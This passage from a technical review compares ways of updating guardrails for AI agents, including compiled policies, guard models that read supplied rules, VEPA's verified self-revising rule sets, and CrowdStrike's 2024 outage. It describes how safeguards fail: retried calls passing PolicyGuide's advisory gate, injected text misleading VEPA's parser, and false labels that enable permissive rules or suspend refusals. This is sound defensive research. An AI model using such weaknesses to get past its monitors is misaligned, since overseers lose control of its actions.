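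PolicyGuard adds about one US cent to the cost of an airline conversation with GPT 5.4 and lengthens it from 32 to 45 seconds on average. Using the smaller GPT 5.4-mini as the verifier almost eliminates the delay but halves the 12-point gain. PolicyGuide's verifier costs $0.34 to $0.56 per conversation and makes conversations about five and a half times as long. An airline conversation goes from 36 seconds to about three and a half minutes. That delay is hard to justify for a simple refund but may be acceptable for a long fault diagnosis.

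### Who checks the compiled rules, and whether they bind the agent

A language model writes PolicyGuard's checklist and a language model reviews it. Kang and colleagues point out that agreement between the two is not independent validation, so they compared the airline checklist with the policy by hand. The checklist reproduced 34 of the policy's 43 requirements exactly and 8 partly, and omitted one, the rule that the cabin class cannot change once the passenger has flown part of the journey. Five of the checklist's 48 items were stricter than the policy.

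The checklist also gave certain premium passengers three free bags, where the policy gives them four. A verifier that relied on it could wrongly require a $50 charge for the fourth bag. The same error would occur if the airline raised the allowance from three to four and nobody recompiled the policy. Because the verifier also receives the original text, it might detect the conflict, but Kang and colleagues caution that it may not resolve it in favour of the policy. They ran their main experiments with these mistakes in place.

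The PolicyGuide researchers checked each frozen graph against the policy and the tool specifications and left it unedited. The software check raised one warning, about a telecom tool for disabling roaming that had no authorisation step. The researchers found the omission correct, because the policy lets the agent enable roaming but not disable it. In both projects, the system's own designers checked the compiled rules. Kang and colleagues say that the owners of a policy should review its workflow before deployment. In a two-tier system, that review would be the slow tier's audit.

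The two systems also differ in whether the agent can ignore them. PolicyGuard's verifier checks every attempted call that would change data, and a blocked call does not run. It does not check what the agent tells the customer, so the agent can still promise a refund that the policy forbids.

In the configuration tested, PolicyGuide is only advisory. After its gate intercepts one unauthorised call, it lets further calls through until the next customer message. Kang and colleagues tested this by forcing retries from 13 saved conversation points. Every immediate retry went through, including all 130 calls in a test with ten retries from each point. The same happened when the verifier crashed while preparing its correction. In the flight example, an agent that repeated its call would change the booking without the customer's agreement. The researchers chose this design to keep agents from getting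 stuck in repeated interceptions. A cooperative agent will often follow the correction.

In a separate test, customers who made false claims about their eligibility succeeded in 8.7% of attempts against PolicyGuide, 12.5% against PolicyGuard and 20% against the agent alone. These customers tried to persuade the agent and did not specifically target the open gate. An operator who wants a slow tier that binds the agent would have to keep the gate closed or place a mandatory guardrail behind PolicyGuide.

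The verifier's prompt says that the software "hard-blocks" a call until the verifier authorises it. This is untrue of the tested configuration, so an auditor who read the prompt without testing the software would misunderstand what the agent can do.

### Guard models that read the current rules

Classifiers that developers train from a written constitution, discussed below, need new training data when the rules change. The guard models in this group need only new text. Four designs from 2026 show how the idea works:

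- Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, built a model that receives a message and a numbered list of rules, and returns "safe" or "unsafe" with the numbers of the violated rules. It does its intermediate reasoning in ten internal vectors rather than in written sentences. A verdict takes about 0.75 seconds, roughly an eleventh of the time that a similar-sized model needs when it writes its reasoning out.
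- *SingGuard* (2026), from the financial-technology company Ant Group, covers images as well as text. It can answer at once, or go through the active rules one by one and record for each whether the content violates it.
- Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ADAGUARD*, describe a model from the bank Capital One that gives a separate verdict on each supplied rule and writes out its reasoning only for the rules it rates as difficult.
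- Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-Guard*, arrange the rules in a tree with 73 end points, or leaves, covering areas such as privacy and cybersecurity. The model first selects the leaf that fits the requested kind of review and then reads only that leaf's rules, along with a general default policy. A complete review takes about 0.24 seconds.

Kazemi Rad and colleagues tested how well such models follow unfamiliar rules by reserving 20 categories of input and writing rules for them that never appeared in training. They measured F1, a score that combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. AdaGuard scored between 86.6 and 88.2 out of 100, depending on how much it reasoned, while DynaGuard-8B, an earlier model that also reads supplied rules, scored 79.6. When AdaGuard reasoned only about difficult rules, it scored the same as when it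 reasoned about all of them, and its average time fell from 11.6 to 7.5 seconds.

WildGuard, whose safety categories are fixed in training, scored 77.5 on the same test, only about two points below DynaGuard-8B. A model can apparently do fairly well by recognising generally harmful content, whatever rules it is given. A better test keeps the content the same and changes the rules so that the correct answer changes.

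*SingGuard* includes such cases in both training and evaluation. For instance, an exemption can make previously forbidden content acceptable. In its slow mode, the model was right in 74% of the cases with changed rules, compared with 65% for the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B. An operator who relied on it for emergency edits would still have to expect about one wrong verdict in four on cases like these.

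Hu and colleagues ran a smaller and more exact test of Jev-Guard, using rules about recipients, publication, storage location, data retention and security authorisation. They edited the rules without changing the model, in 30 cases where the edit reversed the correct answer and 30 controls where it did not change the answer. Jev-Guard has one output that chooses between "compliant" and "violation" and another that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe", and the two sometimes responded differently to the same edit. The compliance output was right both before and after the edit in 21 of the 30 reversed cases and in all 30 controls. The safety output was right in all 30 reversed cases but in only 24 controls, because it continued to flag six cases of data retention that the rules allowed.

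A correct verdict may also have no effect on the agent. In Jev-Guard, the component that allows or blocks actions does not receive the leaf's rules or the verdict based on them. It uses the default policy and the limits the operator has set for the task. Hu and colleagues separated diagnosis from blocking because handling harmful material can be legitimate, as when an investigator saves a phishing email. But this means that an operator who tightens a leaf's rule changes only the diagnosis, not what the agent is allowed to do. LPG, SingGuard and AdaGuard likewise produce verdicts that the surrounding software has to turn into blocks.

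### Why approving the text does not fix the behaviour

Li and colleagues tested whether four existing models' verdicts depend on the supplied rules. They first reordered the rules, which left the correct answers unchanged because the rules had no ranking.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reordered | Consistency of individual verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |
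| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |

DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, lost 7.4 points of accuracy, while GuardReasoner-3B gained 6.4. The gain is no more reassuring than the loss, because the order shouldn't matter. The version of Qwen3-4B that writes out its reasoning changed some of its verdicts but kept almost the same accuracy, because the new errors and new correct answers roughly cancelled out. An auditor who compared only overall accuracy would have missed that the model now treated some users differently.

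Li and colleagues then took content that violated a rule and deleted that rule, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B switched to "safe" in 36% of cases, while Qwen3-4B did so in 64%, or 82% when it wrote out its reasoning. If a company repeals a rule because it blocks honest customers, its guard model may therefore continue to block them.

In a conventional program that checks independent rules, an auditor can approve a rule by reading it, since its position in the file makes no difference. A guard model uses the rule text as one input to a calculation that nobody can follow by reading. It can meet Kaptein and colleagues' requirement that the same inputs give the same result and still change its verdict when two rules swap places, because their order is part of the input. An approval therefore has to identify the exact rule file, the instructions around it and the version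 of the model. A digest of the file, like the one in the Cournot experiment, would at least reveal that somebody had reordered it.

The tighten-only rule also becomes harder to guarantee. Progent's solver can prove that a new list of permissions allows nothing that the old list did not, but nobody can run such a proof on a guard model that reads prose. Even if an operator adds a sentence that only forbids something, the longer list of rules may cause the model to overlook a violation of an older one. Accidentally deleting a rule can be just as dangerous, because SingGuard's design treats content as potentially safe if no active rule covers it.

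One remedy is to call the guard model twice, once with only the audited rules and once with the fast rules, and to let the action proceed only if both verdicts allow it. Fast edits then can't alter the input to the audited check, which restores the intersection S ∩ F but requires a second call. *SingGuard* has a related option that keeps the rules separate from each other during checking but processes the shared content only once. This should stop a new rule from changing the verdict on an old one, although the model may still misinterpret either rule.

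Training can reduce the sensitivity to order. Each of LPG's training examples had a different rule list. On a benchmark with reordered and deleted rules, LPG was right in 72.2% of cases. The version of DynaGuard with the same number of parameters scored 59.5%, and the version with twice as many scored 71.8%. This training seems to make a small model about as good as a larger one, though both are still wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

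### How much testing an edit needs

Because live rules can produce unexpected behaviour, each edit calls for a regression test, which looks for cases that the system handled correctly before the change and handles wrongly after it. If an edit breaks a share r of such cases, the chance that n randomly chosen ones reveal no problem is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

Setting this equal to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n. No failures on 300 cases therefore gives 95% confidence that the edit breaks no more than about 1% of cases. Jev-Guard's compliance output made no mistakes on 30 controls, so its error rate could still be as high as about 10%, even if those controls had been a random sample of real cases. The test set also needs new cases for the edited rule, including requests that come close to violating it but are allowed. Without them, a rule that blocks far too much could pass the test.

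This testing takes a little over a minute for 300 Jev-Guard reviews, at 0.24 seconds each. AdaGuard needs almost an hour if it reasons about every rule and handles one case at a time. PolicyGuide would need more than 17 hours to run 300 airline conversations in sequence, and the verifier fees would be about $120, though an operator could run many conversations at once. An operator can therefore edit a guard model, test it meaningfully and release it the same day, while recompiling a workflow is better suited to a slower schedule.

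### Combining compiled and live rules

Compiled rules give reviewers something definite to approve. A policy owner can notice that a checklist allows three bags instead of four, or that a workflow lets the agent authorise a change before asking for confirmation. PolicyGuard's checklist and PolicyGuide's graph stay the same until somebody recompiles them, unlike the symbolic rules in VEPA (discussed below), which change in response to feedback. Both papers tested a single version of each policy, so neither measured what happens when the original text changes but the compiled version does not.

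Compiling does not make behaviour fully predictable either, because both systems still rely on a language model to decide whether a condition holds. The verifier that rejected a clear "yes" had a checklist. Replacing the verifier with ordinary code would remove this uncertainty but leave much of the policy unchecked. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, which compiles rules into code that does not receive the conversation. It raised GPT 5.4's airline score from 46% to 52%, but lowered Sonnet 4.6's from 72% to 58% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 48% to 44%, largely because it blocked legitimate changes.

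The evidence therefore favours dividing the rules by what it takes to check them. Code can enforce fixed limits such as the maximum number of passengers. A compiled workflow suits procedures that are long, ordered and fairly stable, provided that the policy's owners approve it and it is backed by a mandatory check. Live rules suit urgent restrictions. If the airline discovers that thieves are paying for flight changes with stolen gift cards, an operator can add a temporary ban on gift-card payments for changes to the guard model's rules, test it on saved conversations and release it the same day. The following week, the policy's owners can decide whether to write the ban into the policy and recompile the workflow, or to find a narrower rule that does not affect honest customers with gift cards.

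## A rule set that changes from feedback under a verifier: VEPA

In the systems above, a person decides when a rule changes, by recompiling the policy or editing the text that a guard model reads. An adaptive guardrail changes its own rules in response to its mistakes. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), short for "verified evolving policy for agent guardrails", describes one in which a language model proposes changes and an ordinary program, the verifier, accepts or rejects the new rule set. Every rule in VEPA belongs to the fast tier, so the system is a good test of how much automatic checks can achieve when no rule is protected from change.

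### Guardrails that learn without a verifier

Nguyen and colleagues compare VEPA with two earlier adaptive guardrails, AGrail and LiSA, whose rules are sentences that a language model interprets.

*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of the same language model and a memory of safety checks. When an agent proposes an action, the first copy retrieves the checks for similar actions and revises, merges or adds to them. The second copy deletes checks that seem redundant, mistaken or obstructive, runs the rest and saves the result. No person or conventional program reviews the changes.

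Letting the memory change helped. On a benchmark of safety rules for web-browsing agents, AGrail running on GPT-4o-mini scored 67.9 without a memory, 70.9 with a memory that the researchers had built in advance and frozen, and 84.1 with a memory that kept changing during the test. With the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the scores were 95.6, 96.5 and 99.1. But with a weak model, what the guardrail learns depends heavily on which cases come first. When Luo and colleagues shuffled the cases, accuracy with GPT-4o-mini averaged 72.8% with a standard deviation of 8.3 points, compared with 1.2 points for Claude.

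*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) turns users' reports of mistakes into broad written policies. Where similar cases have different correct answers, it adds narrower local rules. For example, colleagues may share routine information, but not a client's insurance details without a clear need. The guard model receives a broad policy only once the evidence implies a 95% probability that the policy is right at least 55% of the time. That takes about five confirmations if nothing contradicts the policy.

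Kim and colleagues tested this threshold by giving LiSA false reports. When they reversed 20% of the labels, LiSA reached an F1 of 0.917 with the threshold and 0.854 without it. When all the labels were correct, the threshold hardly affected the average (0.962 against 0.959). The threshold therefore helps mainly when feedback is unreliable. But LiSA's policies are still written in prose, and no program can determine in advance whether two of them will lead the guard model toward opposite decisions.

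### From an agent's action to a rule

VEPA avoids prose by converting each action into a typed event, a record whose fields take their values from fixed lists. The record has eight parts, which are actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. For example, the data sensitivity field can be "public" or "confidential". Software can copy some values from the agent's execution log. A language model, called the parser, fills in the rest and enters "unknown" where the log does not determine the value.

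A symbolic rule consists of conditions on these fields and a decision to allow or refuse. One rule from the paper is

refuse if data sensitivity = confidential AND recipient affiliation = external.

A rule applies only if all its conditions hold. If an active rule applies to an event, its decision is final. If none does, the policy abstains and another guardrail has to decide. In one experiment, that fallback is a language model. Checking a rule with three conditions takes about 0.25 milliseconds, but the parser has to be called first, which takes much longer.

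An auditor can misread even rules this simple. Conditions can take the form "is one of" or "is not one of", and VEPA treats "unknown" as an ordinary value. A rule that allows sharing when the data's sensitivity "is not one of: confidential" therefore also allows it when the sensitivity is unknown, unless the rule lists "unknown" among the excluded values. The instructions for the model that writes the rules include a warning about this, but the verifier would accept either version.

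### Two rules that conflict

Suppose the policy contains the rule above and the language model proposes an invented second one:

- Rule 1: refuse if data sensitivity = confidential and recipient affiliation = external.
- Rule 2: allow if action = send email and authorisation = approved.

Each rule looks sensible, but they give opposite decisions when an agent tries to email a confidential contract to an outside law firm and a manager has approved the email.

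The verifier can find the problem before any such email exists. For every pair of rules with opposite decisions, it checks whether a single event could satisfy both sets of conditions. Rules 1 and 2 place conditions on different fields, so an event can satisfy both. The verifier rejects the proposed policy and returns the conflicting pair, with an example event, to the language model.

The model could add "recipient affiliation = internal" to Rule 2, which would block the email to the law firm. It could instead add "authorisation is not one of: approved" to Rule 1, which would let the email through. Both repairs remove the conflict, and the verifier accepts both. Which one the company wants depends on its confidentiality policy, and the verifier contains no information about that policy.

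VEPA's verifier covers every event that the fields can describe, including combinations that have never occurred, whereas an operator can only test a guard model on examples. The similar solver in Progent proves that an update grants no new permissions. VEPA's verifier does not compare permissions, so it will accept an update that allows far more than the previous version, as long as the new rules are consistent with each other.

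### How an update proceeds

VEPA updates its policy in rounds. Each round has six steps:

1. The current active rules decide a batch of new events.
2. Someone supplies the correct decision for some of these events. VEPA divides the labelled events it has collected into failures, which the policy decided wrongly or not at all, and events it decided correctly.
3. A language model receives an existing version of the policy, examples of both kinds and any conflicts found so far. It proposes a patch.
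4. The verifier rejects the patched policy if a rule is malformed or two rules conflict.
5. Software runs each accepted candidate on the failures and on the previously correct events, and records how well it does on each. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the model has proposed up to 30 patches.
6. VEPA selects one candidate, and the evidence gate described below determines which of its rules may act.

A patch can contain five kinds of edit. The model can add a rule for events that no rule covers, delete a harmful or unnecessary rule, rewrite a rule's conditions, split a broad rule into narrower ones, or merge rules that give the same decision.

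Step 5 is a Pareto search. It keeps every candidate policy that no other candidate matches or beats on both scores, and each further patch starts from one of the policies it keeps. The sampling favours kept policies that behave differently from the rest, so the search is less likely to use all its attempts on variants of one idea. At the end, VEPA chooses the kept policy whose lower score of the two is highest.

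Suppose candidate A scores 0.60 on the failures and 0.99 on the previously correct events, while candidate B scores 0.90 and 0.93. VEPA compares their lower scores, 0.60 and 0.90, and chooses B, even though B gets more of the previously correct events wrong. A regression only lowers a candidate's score, whereas a conflict disqualifies it. An operator who considers some regressions unacceptable, such as a newly permitted leak of medical records, would have to add a separate rule to exclude them.

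### How much evidence a rule needs

A rule that fits past failures may be wrong about future events, so VEPA keeps verified rules separate from active ones and applies a rule only when its estimated error rate is low enough.

Let s be the number of labelled events on which the rule's decision was right (confirmations) and c the number on which it was wrong (contradictions). A uniform prior treats every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any evidence arrives. The probabilities of the possible error rates then follow a Beta(1 + c, 1 + s) distribution, which narrows as evidence accumulates. An operator who wants 95% confidence takes the value U below which 95% of this distribution lies and activates the rule if U is no higher than the maximum error. If there are no contradictions,

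U = 1 − 0.05^(1/(s + 1)).

Here is how a rule would fare with a maximum error of 0.15:

| Confirmations | Contradictions | 95% bound on the error rate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.39 | waits |
| 20 | 0 | 0.13 | acts |
| 20 | 1 | 0.20 | suspended |
| 28 | 1 | just under 0.15 | acts again |

Five correct decisions out of five are still compatible with quite a high error rate. A single contradiction after twenty confirmations suspends a rule until it has eight more confirmations.

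In the experiments, Nguyen and colleagues instead set the maximum error at 0.05 and compared it with the median of the distribution rather than the 95% bound. A rule then needs 13 confirmations to pass with no contradictions, about 32 with one and about 51 with two. A rule that has only just passed has almost a 50% chance of having an error rate above 5%. After 13 confirmations, the 95% bound is still about 0.19, and meeting the 5% limit with 95% confidence would take 58 confirmations. Nguyen and colleagues say that the median is not a conservative bound and that they chose it so the policy could grow from little feedback.

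The counts also make the evidence look stronger than it is. When the language model writes or changes a rule, VEPA tests the rule on all earlier labelled events, including those that prompted the model to write it. A new rule may therefore have its 13 confirmations immediately, before it has decided any new events. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the estimates optimistic, and suggest a stricter version that counts only feedback received after the rule was created.

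The stricter version would be slow to respond to rare problems. If an operator labels 100 events a day and a rule covers 1% of them, collecting 13 confirmations takes about 13 days. The shop's engineer, who stopped the split refunds in an afternoon, could not have waited that long. VEPA allows separate settings for the two kinds of rule, so an operator could let new refusals take effect on little evidence and require much more for new permissions, but the experiments used the same settings for both.

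Suspending a rule can make the system more permissive, as can the expiry of an emergency block. When the gate suspends a rule that refuses certain actions, those actions go to the fallback, which may allow them.

### Results on three benchmarks

Nguyen and colleagues used recorded agent behaviour from three benchmarks, ASSEBench-Safety (1,476 examples), ASSEBench-Security (817) and ATBench (1,000). About half of the examples were safe. They shuffled the examples into five different streams and divided each stream into rounds. In every round, each guardrail decided on new events before receiving feedback on them, then received the correct answer for half of the events and updated its rules. VEPA, LiSA and AGrail started without rules.

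By the last round, VEPA's active rules covered about 80% of events in ASSEBench-Safety, 89% in ASSEBench-Security and 88% in ATBench. On the events they covered, VEPA had the highest F1 on all three benchmarks. It scored 0.81 on ASSEBench-Safety, 0.02 above the next best method, and 0.76 on ATBench, 0.09 above the next best.

Further experiments mixed the three benchmarks in one stream. Each F1 score below is the average of the F1 scores for "allow" and "refuse" decisions, so a guardrail cannot score well by refusing everything.

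| Mixed stream, last round | VEPA | LiSA | AGrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels for 50% of events | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Correct labels for 25% | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Correct labels for 10% | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Correct labels for 5% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Labels for 50%, a tenth of them false | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| False labels only on prompt-injection examples | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
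| 30 rounds | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

VEPA's lead is fairly consistent, and its score drops by only 0.07 when the share of labelled events falls from 50% to 5%. The 30-round result is less certain, because VEPA led LiSA by only 0.04 and its score had a standard deviation of 0.07 between streams.

The scoring favours VEPA in the comparisons with 50% correct labels and with a tenth of the labels false, because it counts only events that VEPA's active rules covered. The other guardrails had to decide the same events, but VEPA's evidence gate determined which events counted, and a rule becomes active because it has done well on similar cases. A fairer test counts every event and sends those that VEPA's rules don't cover to a language model. VEPA with this fallback also did better than the other methods in every round after the first.

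Some of the advantage may come from using symbolic rules at all. RIPPER, a rule-learning algorithm from 1995, uses no language model. Working from the same parsed events, it scored 0.79 on the mixed stream with 50% feedback, almost as high as Kim and colleagues' LiSA. But after its updates, it got 12.7% of previously correct examples wrong, compared with 8.5% for LiSA, 7.5% for AGrail and 3.8% for VEPA.

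Nguyen and colleagues measured what each part of VEPA contributes by removing or replacing one part at a time. Without the verifier, F1 on the mixed stream fell by 0.13. It fell by 0.04 when they replaced the Pareto search with one that kept only the latest candidate, and by 0.03 without the evidence gate. The version without a verifier put the language model's patch straight into the policy, so part of the 0.13 drop may come from not comparing candidates.

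These tests covered the whole stream and counted every abstention as an error. Removing the gate lets more rules act, which should reduce abstentions. F1 fell anyway, so the additional rules must have made enough mistakes to outweigh that gain. If abstentions were not counted, the gate's benefit would probably be more than 0.03.

### What the verifier cannot check

VEPA formally guarantees that the same event record and active rules always produce the same decision, but this guarantee does not cover the parser that creates the record. If the parser misreads an action, VEPA applies the rules to the wrong facts. Suppose a malicious document describes an outside address as belonging to the company's internal auditor. If the parser then records the recipient as internal, Rule 1 does not apply and the confidential file may leave the company. The benchmark scores include the parser's ordinary mistakes,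 but Nguyen and colleagues warn that hostile text could also mislead it. They suggest filling more fields directly from trusted execution records. For instance, software could check the address against a list of company domains instead of relying on the document.

The fields also limit what VEPA can learn. It could not have learned to allow one refund per order per day unless the event record included earlier refunds on the same order. The field list, the verifier and the gate's settings stay fixed during operation. They govern how rules are written and when those rules may act, but they do not require VEPA to refuse any particular action.

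Labels are another weak point. In the experiments, the benchmarks supplied the correct answers and the researchers revealed a random sample of them. In practice, a customer whose legitimate request fails will complain, while a leak may go unnoticed for months. If most reports concern wrongful refusals, they will mostly contradict rules that refuse and confirm rules that allow, so the policy will become more permissive even if every report is true. Kim and colleagues caution that real reports may be delayed, correlated or systematically wrong, and no experiment on either system reproduced these conditions.

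An attacker could exploit the gate more directly. Under the paper's settings, if the language model proposed a rule allowing a kind of event that nobody else had reported, 13 false labels on such events would activate it. A single false label would suspend a correct refusal rule that had between 13 and 31 confirmations. In the experiment on targeted attacks, Nguyen and colleagues falsified 10% of the observed labels, all on examples of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the agent reads). VEPA's overall F1 of 0.83 suggests that it tolerates scattered false labels, but does not measure how many prompt injections got through. The attack also did not concentrate its false labels on one rule, which a patient adversary would do.

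### Gradual drift and a fixed core

VEPA measures regressions against the policy from the previous round. Suppose each update breaks 1% of the cases that the policy still handles correctly, and nothing repairs them. After 20 updates, the policy handles only 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of the originally correct cases correctly, although each comparison showed a loss of just 1%.

Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon's *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulates a manufacturer that keeps submitting new versions of a diagnostic program. Each version is 2.5 percentage points worse than the last at either detecting the disease or ruling it out in healthy patients, and 1.25 points better at the other. The decline alternates between the two measures, so both are 1.25 points lower after every second update. The program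 consistently deteriorates under an approval policy that compares each version only with its predecessor and tolerates a loss of up to 5 points on one measure if the other improves.

Comparing every version with the original instead would stop a steady decline below the starting point, but a program that had improved a lot could then lose most of the improvement and still pass. In a second simulation, where the submitted versions alternated between getting better and getting worse, this policy did about as badly as approving everything. Feng and colleagues got better control by requiring each new version to be acceptable compared with all previously approved versions.

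VEPA has some protection against drift. It keeps all the labelled events it has seen, so if an update breaks a case, that case counts as a failure in the next round and the language model may repair it. F1 also rose over most of the streams, so gains exceeded losses overall. But F1 can rise even when an important protection disappears, and the experiments could not show whether VEPA preserves an audited policy because VEPA started without one. If an operator loaded a policy that lawyers had reviewed, the language model could delete or rewrite any rule in it in the first update.

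A fixed audited core would prevent this, and VEPA could support one with modest changes. The operator would lock certain refusal rules so that no patch could delete, rewrite, split or merge them. The existing verifier would then reject any new permission that overlapped with a locked refusal, which amounts to a tighten-only rule. The evidence gate must not apply to the core, because a few false reports could then suspend it. The core should also contain only refusals. If it contained permissions, the conflict check would stop the language model from adding an urgent refusal within their scope, as happens with Progent's generic policies.

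Locked rules protect only what someone thought to write down. A fixed test set can reveal losses elsewhere, including harm to legitimate work. The operator would collect audited cases with known answers and require every new policy to get, say, 97% of them right. If the original policy got them all right and each update broke 1% of those still correct, the fourth update would lower the score to about 96% and fail. The test measures the total loss since the audit, however small each step is. If the cases are raw logs rather than event records, the test can also cover the whole system, including the parser. It cannot include attacks nobody has seen yet, which is one reason to also release updates in stages, as the Alignment Flywheel (discussed below) does.

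The test set loses its value if the updates adapt to it. VEPA's stored events cannot serve as this test set, because the language model sees examples from them when it writes patches. In their experiments, Kim and colleagues kept a separate test set of up to 500 cases that LiSA never learned from, but they used it to measure progress, not to approve updates.

Keeping the test cases secret is not quite enough, because the test results also reveal information about them. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who submitted 50 changes to a model and learned only whether each had passed a test on the same 100 cases. All the changes were harmful, but the developer kept pursuing those that passed. An ordinary statistical test approved at least one harmful change in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the test indicated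 that accuracy had improved, although on average it had fallen.

Procedures that allow for repeated testing reduced the 75% to the intended 10%. They require stronger evidence for each change, so they also reject good ones. In a second simulation with 15 opportunities to update and mostly beneficial changes, the simplest correction approved an average of two changes and the best approved 5.5. VEPA may evaluate 30 candidates in every round, so an operator should run the fixed test only on the candidate that VEPA finally selects, return only a pass or fail, and replace the test cases from time to time.

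## A fast update that crashed computers worldwide: CrowdStrike in July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a file of new detection rules that crashed their Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the crash affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows devices (*Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). Many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services, so airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and emergency call lines failed. Although the incident involved security software rather than the governance of an AI model, it is relevant here because CrowdStrike divided its updates into a slow tier and a fast one, and later published a detailed account of what went wrong between them.

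### Sensor code and Rapid Response Content

CrowdStrike's main product relies on a sensor, a program that runs on customers' computers, watches for signs of an attack and can block it. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor.

The slow tier is the sensor's code, which includes its machine-learning models. CrowdStrike put each new version through automated and manual tests, ran it on its own computers, released it to early adopters and then offered it to everyone. Customers could keep any of their machines one or two versions behind.

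CrowdStrike's fast tier is "Rapid Response Content", configuration data that describes suspicious behaviour. The sensor's code contains templates with fixed fields, and CrowdStrike's engineers write rules by filling those fields with patterns to match. This lets the sensor recognise a new kind of attack without new code. VEPA similarly combines a fixed list of fields with changing rules. Before a release, a program called the Content Validator checked the new rules against the template's definition, and the file then went to all customers at once. Customers could delay updates to the sensor's code but not to the content.

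Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, testified at a hearing in September 2024 that the company released 10 to 12 content updates a day, or about 4,000 a year (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025). Even if only one update in 10,000 crashed customers' computers, there would be a worldwide outage about every two and a half years. A fast tier that updates this often needs a very low fault rate, or a way to keep a single fault from reaching everyone.

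### Twenty values for twenty-one fields

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mistake that had been in the sensor's code for almost five months:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor version with a new template for attacks that abuse named pipes, which are channels that programs use to exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 fields, but the code supplied values for only 20.
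2. CrowdStrike's tests did not reveal the mismatch. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, and every rule in them had a wildcard, meaning "match anything", in the 21st field. The sensor therefore never had to look at a 21st value.
3. On 5 March, the template passed a stress test and CrowdStrike released the first rule based on it. Three more rules followed in April. All four left the 21st field unused and worked as expected.
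4. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. The Validator assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values, as the definition stated, and passed the file.
5. The next time Windows notified the sensor of activity on a pipe, the sensor looked for the 21st value in a list of 20. It read the number that happened to lie just beyond the end of the list, treated it as a memory address and tried to read from there. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

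As a safeguard, the code checked that an address was not zero before using it, since zero often means a value is missing. The stray number was not zero, so it passed. The code did not check whether the list had a 21st entry.

In an ordinary application, such an error closes only that program. But part of CrowdStrike's sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a failure stops the whole computer. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* uses crash reports to confirm the faulty read and notes that kernel code cannot fail and restart as an application can.

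CrowdStrike released the July rules without trying them on a running sensor because it trusted the March stress test, the Validator and the four earlier successes. But none of the earlier rules used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence that a rule using it would work. Three hundred more rules with wildcards in that field would not have helped, because the regression formula given earlier holds only if the test cases resemble those that occur in use.

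The Validator had a different weakness. It checked the fast update against a description of the slow tier, and that description was wrong. Running the file on a real sensor would have exposed the error. Microsoft's certification programme tests each new sensor version with real content files, but only those that exist at the time, so certification in February could not cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote in July. Likewise, an auditor's approval of a slow tier together with its current fast rules does not cover later changes to those rules.

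### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the machines

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it with a good version at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Computers that connected only after that were not affected, but those that had already crashed often could not receive the replacement.

The sensor had saved the faulty file on the computer's disk. Security drivers load early during startup so that malicious software cannot load before them. An affected machine would therefore restart, read the file and crash again, often before it could download the corrected version. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024) advised customers to restart the machine to give it another chance to download that version, preferably over a network cable, because a wired connection comes up faster than Wi-Fi. If that failed, someone had to start Windows in a restricted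 mode, delete the file and restart normally. An encrypted disk could also require a recovery key. For a cloud server, an administrator could detach the disk, connect it to a healthy server, delete the file there and return the disk to the original server.

Repairing the crashed machines took far longer than withdrawing the update. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) dates the first automated repair techniques to 22 July. The number of Windows sensors online was back to more than 97% of its level before the update by 24 July, and to about 99% by 29 July. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% is close to full recovery. Both percentages include sensors on machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines working again on 24 July must have been lower than 97%. At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell cited an estimate by the insurer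 Parametrix that the incident caused $5.4 billion in losses.

Rollback worked as designed on CrowdStrike's side but failed on the customers' computers because it depended on the same machines that the update had broken. An operator who relies on rollback therefore needs a way to restore the previous version even when the updated software does not work.

### The remedies and the faults they address

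The root cause analysis makes six findings. The table pairs each one with the company's main remedies.

| Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The definition listed 21 fields and the code supplied 20 values | Code that supplies all 21, and a check during the building of the sensor that the two numbers agree |
| The sensor did not check whether a value existed before reading it | A bounds check, which stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list |
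| Tests had only wildcards in the 21st field | Automated tests with a specific pattern in every field |
| The Validator assumed that the sensor supplied 21 values | A check that rules do not use more fields than the sensor supplies |
| CrowdStrike tested the first rule for a template but not each later one | Tests of every new rule before release |
| New rules reached all customers at once | Staged rollout, with customers choosing when to receive updates |

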